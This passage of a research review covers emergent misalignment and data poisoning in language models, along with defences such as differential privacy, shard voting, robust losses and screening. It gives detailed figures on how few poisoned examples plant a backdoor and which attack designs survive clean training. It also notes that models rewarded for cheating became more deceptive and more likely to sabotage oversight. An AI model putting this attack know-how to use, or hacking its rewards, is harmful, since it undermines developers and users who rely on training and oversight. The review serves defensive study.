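Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, without giving the model any bad answers to copy. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training. Rewarding wrong answers is artificial, and a more realistic set-up had a narrower effect. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main misalignment test.

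The team kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong (1,500 examples) or when 75% of the programs were insecure (4,500 examples). The 295 pieces of career advice that were enough to misalign OLMo 3 would make up only 5% of such a dataset. The two teams used different models and subjects, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the good examples in a dataset matter as well as the number of bad ones.

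Good examples may partly hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompts contained a cue that resembled the coding data, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The thresholds of 25% and 75% therefore mark where misalignment becomes visible on ordinary questions, and the model may learn it from a much smaller share of bad data.

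These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use a few dozen questions at most, and that changing the questions, the judge or the cut-off score changes the result. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. A threshold from one study is therefore a poor guide to what another would find.

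### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of good health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the original bad data was unrelated to health.

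In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a quick recovery can be misleading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples appeared to realign the model, and further risky advice then failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They studied a single model, mostly with one dataset, so their result doesn't overturn OpenAI's, but it does mean that researchers should match a small repair set to the bad data in length and style before crediting the repair to the set's content.

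Dubiński and colleagues also tested a much larger repair set of 10,000 examples of good behaviour. After training on it, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

### Elicitation or new learning

Elicitation is training that brings out a behaviour the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as elicitation. Pretraining text is full of villains, trolls and satirists, so the model learns to write as such characters. Bad advice is more likely to come from one of them than from a helpful assistant. Strengthening a malicious persona therefore lowers the loss on all the bad examples at once, and the model also starts to show the persona's other behaviours. The rival explanation is that fine-tuning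 teaches the model something new, such as a general tendency to give harmful answers, which then spreads because related subjects share parameters.

A rough calculation shows why elicitation would need so few examples. Suppose the model starts out treating a helpful persona as a million times more likely than a malicious one, and the malicious persona is 10% more likely to give each bad answer in the data. Every bad example multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 1.1, so 145 of them make the two personas about equally likely. If every good example divides the odds by 1.1, the malicious persona becomes the likelier one only when bad examples outnumber good ones by about 145. In a large dataset, slightly more than half the examples must therefore be bad.

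In this picture, OpenAI's 25% threshold for health would mean that one piece of bad health advice counts as much as three good ones. The 75% threshold for code would mean it takes three insecure programs to outweigh one secure one. This is plausible, since insecure code could easily come from a careless programmer with no bad intentions. But training doesn't literally calculate these odds, and a single persona for all situations can't explain why some models are misaligned only when the prompt contains a cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn different personas for different contexts.

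The most direct evidence for elicitation comes from GPT-4o's activations, which Wang and colleagues broke down into a large number of features using a sparse autoencoder. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any bad training data, so the model could already produce this behaviour. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, which suggests that they relied on it. Nine other features, several related to sarcasm, also affected misalignment, and different datasets activated different combinations.

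The reinforcement learning results also support elicitation. Six thousand written answers could teach a model a lot about being malicious, but a score for each answer carries far less information, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes writes. The fine-tuning results don't fit another explanation, that bad data simply erases safety training. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

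Some findings fit both explanations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model usually became more misaligned as its loss on risky financial advice fell. Paulo and colleagues found that training on the least influential fifth of their career advice produced less misalignment on unrelated questions and less bad career advice. A model that learns the narrow task better should become more misaligned whether the broad behaviour is old or new. Quick realignment is also ambiguous, given what Rao and colleagues found about answer length.

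The experiments with one maths question suggest a more useful test. If training elicits an ability the model already has, the model should sometimes show it before training, and a tiny dataset or even random rewards should be enough to make it common. If the ability is new, as with SynLogic, training should need a full dataset, and neither a tiny one nor random rewards should work. Researchers could test a value the same way by sampling the original model's answers many times before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee's filtering results for OLMo 3, described in the previous section, also suggest that training elicits what the model already has.

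Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations of emergent misalignment rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly. A direct comparison would vary only the pretraining data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this on a small scale, with artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. It varied the share of misaligned data in pretraining, trained the model to behave well, and then trained it for eight steps on the misaligned version of one task.

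When that task was easy, the amount of misaligned pretraining data made little difference to how widely the misalignment spread. When the task was hard, more misaligned pretraining data made the misalignment spread further, from about 0.20 to 0.37 relative to the effect on the trained task itself. Prior exposure therefore seems to matter most for behaviours that are hard to learn from scratch. It isn't clear whether giving bad medical advice would be easy or hard for a large language model to learn, and finding out would mean pretraining several versions of one.

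## How few poisoned examples are enough

Some of the examples that shape a model may come from an attacker. Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can post, and developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, because a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present can go undetected in ordinary tests. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends partly on the weight each one gets and partly on whether clean examples teach the opposite.

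### Ten responses in ten thousand

If an attacker planted ten of the 10,000 responses in the earlier set, where σ/β = 2, and each scored 3σ above the average, each would have a weight of e⁶, or about 403. The average weight in the set is e², or about 7.4. The ten would make up 0.1% of the data but 5.2% of the total weight (about 4,030 of 77,900). If the developer capped weights at 20, the average weight would fall to 3.6 and the poisoned share to 0.55%. With σ/β = 1 and no cap, the poisoned share would be 1.2%.

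The result depends heavily on the score. If the ten poisoned examples had only average scores, they would hold 0.014% of the uncapped weight at σ/β = 2, about a seventh of what equal weighting would give them. Exponential weighting therefore suppresses poison that the scorer rates low and amplifies poison that it overrates. An attacker who can change the scores as well as the responses can give the poison high scores directly.

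Researchers have mostly tested poisoned examples without this kind of weighting, so they report how many are enough as a number or a share of training examples.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Most got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, though some of the smaller ones got half or double that amount. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

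The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was 22 times smaller for the largest model, with no clear loss of effect.

To test more directly whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share, except that the model needed more examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. They suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate training updates.

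Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In some of them, the assistant complied with a harmful request that included a trigger. For each of these, the data also contained an example in which the assistant refused a harmful request without the trigger. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those that didn't.

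Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these runs. On that curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%. They warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the curve is a poor guide to much larger datasets. For a dataset of 10 million, the curve gives 36 poisoned examples, while a straight line through the same two points gives about 370.

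Larger updates can also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut that number from 90 to 20. A higher learning rate also enlarges the updates from clean examples, so it isn't the same as giving extra weight to only the poisoned ones. Still, the number fell by a factor of only 4.5, which suggests that a response with 55 times the average weight replaces far fewer than 55 ordinary ones.

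All these backdoors are simple, with a fixed phrase setting off gibberish, another language or compliance. A more complicated trigger may need more examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning the labels can't install a backdoor if no efficient algorithm can learn, from labelled examples, the rule that separates triggered inputs from all others. This is because training on poisoned examples amounts to running a learning algorithm on that rule.

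Kaneko tested backdoors on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models could learn a backdoor whose trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, but the attack did no better than chance when the trigger depended on a rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem. So 250 poisoned documents are enough only if the trigger's rule is easy enough to learn from that many examples.

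### Poisoned preference data

Early attacks on preference data used larger shares of poisoned examples. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work from the first years of RLHF in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model. Typically, the attacker adds a trigger to some prompts and swaps the labels so the harmful response counts as the better one. Studies of preference-data poisoning have often reported only the share, so they can't show whether ten times as much clean data would have required ten times as many poisoned examples.

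Dutta and colleagues also replaced the fixed trigger phrase with a type of user, an angry person who asks for help with violence. They poisoned the data with a small set of representative angry phrases. The resulting backdoor responded to angry phrases that were not in the training data more reliably than backdoors built on fixed phrases did.

The training method matters at least as much as the share of poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs made a small Qwen3 model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the trigger after DPO, and flipping 2% raised this to 100%. With a reward model and PPO, flipping 5% had almost no effect.

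The difference probably comes from the source of the harmful responses. DPO trains the model directly on the harmful response in each flipped pair, and the pair keeps a high weight until the model ranks the two responses as the label does. PPO trains on responses that the model writes itself, so if the model refuses every triggered request, the poisoned reward model has no harmful answers to reward.

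### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues mainly studied attacks that poison more than one stage of training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of these refusals by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests without it.

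Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then brought compliance with triggered requests close to zero in all four models. A developer who tested only the final model would have found nothing wrong. When the team also poisoned the preference data, each attack made the other more effective. The table shows the results for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) after DPO.

| Share of refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Share of preference pairs flipped | Compliance with triggered harmful requests |
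|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget should split it between the stages. But their budget adds percentages of two different datasets, so equal budgets don't mean equal numbers of examples. The 0.5% in the fourth row is about 22 examples. The table does show that these 22 examples, which look harmless after clean DPO, reduce the amount of preference poison an attacker needs.

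With PPO, neither attack worked alone, but together they worked on the three larger models. This fits the explanation above, because the fine-tuning poison gets the model to write some harmful answers, which the poisoned reward model can then reward. The attacks failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model even with 10% of the pairs flipped.

According to the paper, clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. The two-stage results are weak evidence for this because the preference data in those runs was already poisoned, so they didn't test whether the backdoor could return after clean training. A three-stage experiment in the same paper is a closer test, and its result is evidence against the claim. After poisoned fine-tuning and then clean DPO, poisoned PPO failed to revive the backdoor.

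### A backdoor that survived clean post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text and kept all later training data clean. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with rule-based scores to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by writing terminal commands. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. It made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents in the most effective version.

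After all the clean training, the largest agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) for 92.7% of the triggered requests. In single attempts, it wrote the command 50.9% of the time. It almost never did so on requests without the trigger.

The backdoor was stronger in larger models. On the same measure, the success rate was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% with 1.7 billion. In the largest model, clean SFT raised the average success rate from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%, probably because the model had to learn how to respond to requests as an agent before the backdoor could work. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

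The form of the poison made an even larger difference. The 92.7% success rate comes from ordinary prose documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command had a success rate of 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a belief from the prose that it can use in many situations, whereas the conversations teach it a response pattern that later training easily overwrites.

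The success rate also varied with the trigger. It was 92.7% for file paths containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request, but 10.5% for a rare string of symbols. Some of the gap may come from how well the command fitted the test requests. Those with file paths asked for help setting up software, where running a downloaded script is natural, while those with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, from which the team had deliberately excluded downloads and installations.

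Hu and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned examples for the largest model to see how small a share was enough. They used the rare string and did one training run at each level.

| Share of tokens poisoned | Triggered requests with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% |

These runs can't show how quickly the 92.7% rate would fall, because the team didn't test smaller shares of poisoned examples with the file-path trigger. The lowest two results are also too close to rank. A rate of 1.4% is 14 requests out of 1,000, which could reflect as few as 14 malicious commands in 32,000 attempts.

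The lowest level corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. But these documents were much shorter, so the total amount of text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. Even so, the backdoor was barely detectable, whereas the one in Souly and colleagues' experiment was reliable. The difference could come from the harder behaviour or from the clean post-training, which the models that wrote gibberish didn't go through.

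### Why one backdoor faded and the other lasted

Both teams used clean DPO on data from the same collection of harmlessness preferences, but the training erased one backdoor and left the other intact. The shares of poisoned data were similar, but the counts were very different. Sanderson and colleagues used 22 poisoned examples in their main DPO experiments, which made up 0.09% of their fine-tuning data, and even the 90 examples made up only 0.37%. Hu and colleagues planted about 500,000 documents.

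The amount of poisoned data can't be the whole explanation, because the sample conversations that Hu and colleagues planted also made up 0.1% of the tokens and mostly failed to survive. A better explanation is whether the clean data contradicts the backdoor. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and clean preference training taught it to refuse them. The trigger was an ordinary English sentence, so that training could easily carry over to requests that contained it. The agent's backdoor was a terminal command, and the clean data taught the agent to write terminal commands, while none of the safety data was about downloading scripts.

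Other results fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues review earlier pretraining experiments in which a gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO, but backdoors for harmful compliance mostly didn't. In their own experiments, continued pretraining on ordinary text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The questions didn't need to contain the trigger, because they taught the model not to answer in German.

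In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), fine-tuning a poisoned reasoning model on clean data barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 81.0% to 80.0%. Further training on clean data is therefore not enough by itself to remove the poisoning, and the content of that data matters.

The strength of the clean training may also matter. The agents' DPO stage lasted about 220 updates, at a fifth of the learning rate that Sanderson and colleagues used, so it may have been too weak to remove much of the backdoor. But the agents had also gone through five passes over more than 140,000 clean SFT examples, and the backdoor was stronger afterward.

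No experiment has yet separated these explanations. A direct test would train the poisoned agents on clean examples that omit the trigger and show an assistant declining to run unknown scripts. If clean examples weaken the backdoor by contradicting it, a few hundred of these should weaken it more than thousands of general safety examples.

### Count or share

Attacking a large model takes much more poisoned text if attackers need a fixed share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. For OLMo 3, 0.1% of the pretraining data would be 5.9 billion tokens, about 14,000 times as much text as the 250 documents. Attackers might still be able to poison that large a share. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset.

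Both can be right under a version of the earlier weighted-average model. Suppose a model's initial tendency to refuse counts as 10 examples of refusal, and an attacker adds P examples in which the model complies after a trigger. No clean example contains the trigger, so the model complies with triggered requests P/(P + 10) of the time. The attacker needs 90 poisoned examples to reach 90% compliance, however much clean data there is.

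If the attacker wants the model to comply without any trigger, and the clean data contains C refusals of the same kind of request, then P poisoned examples produce a compliance rate of P/(P + C + 10). Reaching 90% takes 9,090 poisoned examples if C is 1,000 and about 900,000 if C is 100,000, so the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean refusals.

Real models generalise from one input to another, so clean refusals should weaken a triggered behaviour a little. Suppose each clean refusal counts as one ten-thousandth of a refusal on a triggered request. The attacker then needs 91 poisoned examples against 1,000 clean refusals, 180 against 100,000 and 9,090 against 10 million. The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant at first and then grows in proportion to the clean data. Souly and colleagues found a near-constant count over a 20-fold range of clean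 data in pretraining and a 100-fold range in fine-tuning. The pretraining data for OLMo 3 is 23 times as large as their largest dataset, and it isn't known whether the count stays nearly constant at that size.

Hu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size in their runs with a low share of poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned examples fell along with the share. These runs therefore don't let us separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share.

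*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) partly explains why a tiny share of poisoned examples can be enough. It analyses a very simple classifier and calculates how strong, and therefore how visible, a trigger has to be for a given share of poisoned examples. If the classifier can't learn new features, cutting the share by a factor of 22 requires a trigger 4.7 times as strong. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the trigger only has to be 2.2 times as strong. In both cases the change in accuracy on clean inputs is proportional to the square of the share, so a small share barely affects it. Experiments on image classifiers showed the same advantage for learned features. But the theory still requires a stronger trigger as the share falls, so it doesn't fully explain the result of Souly and colleagues, who kept their trigger the same.

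General damage to a model does depend on the share of its training text that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of the pretraining text and compared each model with an otherwise identical one trained on clean text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, showed a relative increase on clean text that was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share.

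Simple theory predicts that this power is 2, because a small share of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to the share, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. Ten times as much clean data would then cut the damage by a factor of about 100. The power that Halder and colleagues measured isn't a whole number and changes with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the data. Whatever the exact power, adding clean data reduces this kind of damage.

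Changing a model's values broadly should be more like this general damage than like planting a backdoor, because clean examples keep teaching the original values. The emergent misalignment results support this, since OpenAI had to make at least a quarter of its health data wrong before GPT-4o visibly misbehaved on ordinary questions. This evidence is indirect, and perplexity doesn't measure values. None of these teams ran a proper test, which would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, increase the clean data, and measure something like refusals or political stances without a trigger.

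A value that the clean data rarely covers may be nearly as easy to poison as the response to a trigger. In the first section's invented dataset, refusals of prescription requests have a total weight of 149, but there is only one refusal of a request for a stranger's home address. Adding eight compliant answers of weight 1 to each kind of request would lower the refusal rate from 99% to 94% for prescriptions and from 50% to 10% for home addresses.

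## Limiting what a few examples can do

Capping the weights limits how much any one response can count in training, but 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor without any extra weight. Some of the other safeguards developers can add guarantee a limit on the damage, while others depend on finding the bad examples first. Nearly all of these safeguards can also suppress rare examples that the model needs.

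### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. Its main purpose is to keep models from revealing personal records, but an example that barely affects the model is of little use to an attacker either. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets that differ in one example, and any outcome of training, such as a model that complies with most requests containing a trigger. Training is private at level (ε, δ) if

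probability of the outcome with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

At each update, the usual algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), clips every example's gradient to a maximum length, so that neither an unusual text nor a heavy training weight can push the model beyond that limit. It then adds enough random noise to hide whether any single example was present.

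Changing one example multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. An attacker's k changes can be treated as a sequence of single changes, so together they multiply the probability by at most e^(kε).

| ε | 1 example changed | 10 examples changed | 250 examples changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 8 | 3,000 | 6 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10⁸⁶⁸ |

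Suppose one clean training run in 1,000 would produce an unacceptable model. If ε = 0.1, changing ten examples could raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 1,000. If ε = 8, the limit is far above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the risk at all.

In practice, DP-SGD can protect against more poisoned examples than its guarantee covers. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, trained Llama 3.2 3B to classify the sentiment of sentences and planted a trigger word meant to force one answer. Without DP-SGD, 67 poisoned examples out of 67,349 made the attack succeed 98.9% of the time. DP-SGD cut this to 2.0% at ε = 1 and 3.6% at ε = 8. With 673 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about half the time despite DP-SGD, and with 3,367 the defence had almost no effect.

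Even at ε = 1, the formal limit on the effect of 67 examples is a factor of e⁶⁷, which is too large to explain this success. Clipping and noise probably kept the poisoned gradients from having much effect while there were few of them. The weaker setting, ε = 8, worked nearly as well and reduced accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points, compared with up to 7.6 at ε = 1. But choosing between two sentiments is much simpler than answering open-ended requests, so a chat model might lose more accuracy.

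Differential privacy reduced performance more in preference training. When Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at ε = 16, the model favoured the preferred response in only 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy. Training also took six times as long, because DP-SGD handles each example's gradient separately.

Pretraining with differential privacy is possible, but it reduces the model's factual knowledge. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model at ε ≤ 2. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. The privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted would fill about 410 such sequences, so the limit on their combined effect would be a factor of e⁸²⁰,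 which is too large to be useful.

### Protecting only the labels

Jiang and colleagues need less noise because they protect only the preference label and treat the text as public. Flipping a DPO label changes the gradient only along the line that makes response A more likely and response B less likely, so they only need to add noise along that line.

At the start of training, a pair in ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the preferred response with a factor of 0.5. At ε = 1, the private version uses a factor of 1.08, pushing towards the preferred response in 73% of cases and towards the rejected one in the other 27%. The average push is still 0.5 towards the preferred response, but anyone who sees a single update can't be sure which response the annotator preferred. The Qwen model trained this way reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO.

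This result is good for annotators' privacy but a weak defence against poisoning. It places no limit on an attacker who adds new text, and at ε = 1 it still allows ten flipped labels to make an outcome up to about 22,000 times as likely. A second pass through the data also doubles ε. Stronger label privacy lowers performance more. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* reports a 2025 comparison on a small Llama model in which private training scored 0.530 at ε = 0.1 and 0.607 at ε = 2, while ordinary DPO scored 0.704.

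### Training on separate shards

Another defence splits the data into separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every token of the answer. An example can affect only the model that trained on its shard, so k changed examples can change at most k votes.

Each changed vote can move from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The leading answer therefore stays ahead after any k changes if the gap is at least 2k + 1. If 400 of 500 models vote to refuse and 100 vote to comply, the gap is 300, so refusal still wins after any 149 changes.

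Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also calculate how many changes it would take to produce a particular harmful answer. Suppose three harmless answers get 200, 190 and 110 votes. Five changes could alter the winner, but an attacker would need about 130 to make a harmful answer win if it started with no votes.

In one experiment, researchers split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 shards of 100, fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on each, and had the resulting models vote on which tool to call. In the median test case, forcing a different tool call would take at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single GPU, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would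 remove most of the delay.

The guarantee was much weaker for preference data, which was split into only 20 shards. Twenty votes can protect against at most nine changes. With simple voting, the first token was provably safe from one changed pair for 86% to 95% of prompts, and from nine changed pairs for 10% to 46%.

Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to insert a chosen subject into the model's answers. That is far more poisoning than the guarantee covers, but voting still cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the worst case. This may be partly because each model was trained on only about a twentieth of the poisoned pairs. Testing one of the 20 models alone would show how much the voting contributed.

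The models trained on the shards all start from the same pretrained model, so voting can't remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. Voting can also remove good behaviour. If only 100 of the 500 shards contain a refusal of some rare request, and the pretrained model doesn't already refuse it, the 400 models trained on the other shards outvote the 100 trained to refuse.

### Losses for flipped labels

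Some preference losses assume that a fraction f of the labels are wrong. One of them, robust DPO, uses the formula below, as given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where L(A, B) is the DPO loss when the label favours A:

[(1 − f) × L(A, B) − f × L(B, A)] / (1 − 2f)

If A is truly better, the label is A with probability 1 − f and B with probability f. Averaging the formula over both cases gives exactly L(A, B), the loss on a correct label. At f = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information.

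Robust DPO adds f/(1 − 2f) to every pair's usual training weight of 1 − σ(m). With f = 0.1, it adds 0.125. In the earlier example of 90 learned pairs and 10 that the model ranks the wrong way, the 10 then hold 44% of the weight instead of 84%, and the ESS rises from 14 to 44. The suspicious pairs lose no weight, but the learned pairs keep enough to oppose them.

Another approach reduces the influence of suspect pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes ROPO as weakening the gradients of uncertain pairs and repeatedly filtering out those that look mislabelled. The gradient of the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m), shrinks when the model strongly disagrees with a label. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compares these losses on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with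 ten runs for each result. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Loss | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |

Ordinary DPO lost only five points when 40% of the labels were wrong, and robust DPO did no better. ROPO and the sigmoid loss were ahead even on clean labels, so only part of their advantage comes from handling wrong labels.

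These flips were random, whereas an attacker chooses which labels to flip. If every pair with a trigger has a flipped label, the error rate is 100% for those pairs and zero for the rest. Robust DPO then pushes the model slightly harder towards the harmful response than ordinary DPO, because it adds its constant to those pairs too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the error rate depends on the example, which is closer to this kind of attack.

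A preference pair may also have no right answer. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that earlier robust losses don't clearly separate uninformative pairs from pairs with flipped labels. This matters a lot for values, since a loss that discounts unusual labels can also discount a minority's sincere judgement.

### Screening the data

Screening removes suspicious examples before training. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs and used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features related to safety. They scored each pair by how much more the preferred response activated the safe features than the rejected response did, and how much more the rejected response activated the unsafe ones.

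Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. The gain is small, since removing pairs at random moved the smaller model's score between 91.2 and 93.0. Dropping 10% helped less, and Shi and colleagues suggest this is because heavier filtering discards rare borderline cases that the model needs.

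An attacker could use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. Flipping the labels of the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1, while flipping random labels did no harm. A developer could use the ranking to choose which labels people should double-check. But Shi and colleagues screened ordinary data without planted flips, and they tested only reward models. A reward model trained on poisoned pairs might also learn misleading features.

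Screening works best when the poisoned text looks odd. Waheed and colleagues tested ONION, which deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. It cut their attack's success rate to about 8%, however many examples they had poisoned, and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Their trigger was the meaningless string "cf". An ordinary English sentence, like the trigger Sanderson and colleagues used, would be much harder to spot this way.

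When poisoned examples are rare, a filter can flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones. The judge in Rosser and Lee's test caught 97% of the harmful examples but also flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, screening OLMo 3's 2.27 million SFT examples for 100 poisoned ones would catch 97 and flag about 61,000 clean ones. People can't read that many carefully, and deleting them all might remove some of the rare examples the model depends on.

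### Sources and copies

Recording each example's source lets a developer limit the influence of whole sources instead of single examples. If all of one contractor's responses go into the same shard, a dishonest contractor controls one vote, however many responses they write. The record also makes it easier to repair a model. Goodfire, for example, got its largest reduction in harmful compliance by leaving out whole sources.

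Repeating an example can partly substitute for adding more examples. Removing duplicates stops attackers from gaining influence this way, but simple matching won't catch poison that they reword each time. Duplicates also weaken differential privacy. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and its privacy guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. At ε = 2, seven copies of a one-sequence document raise the multiplicative limit on its influence from 7.4 to 1.2 million.

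The training method can rule out some kinds of tampering. Sanderson and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with rule-based scores uses no preference labels, so there are none to flip. But the rules cover only behaviour that a program can check, which leaves out most questions of value.

### When the rare example is the right one

The main objection to all these safeguards is that a rare example may be the only one that teaches the right conduct in a rare case. This is a version of the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman's long-tail argument. Real data contain many unusual kinds of cases, each with only one or two examples. A training method can't distinguish errors from examples of cases that users will bring up later, so a method that ignores all these rare examples will do worse on the unusual cases.

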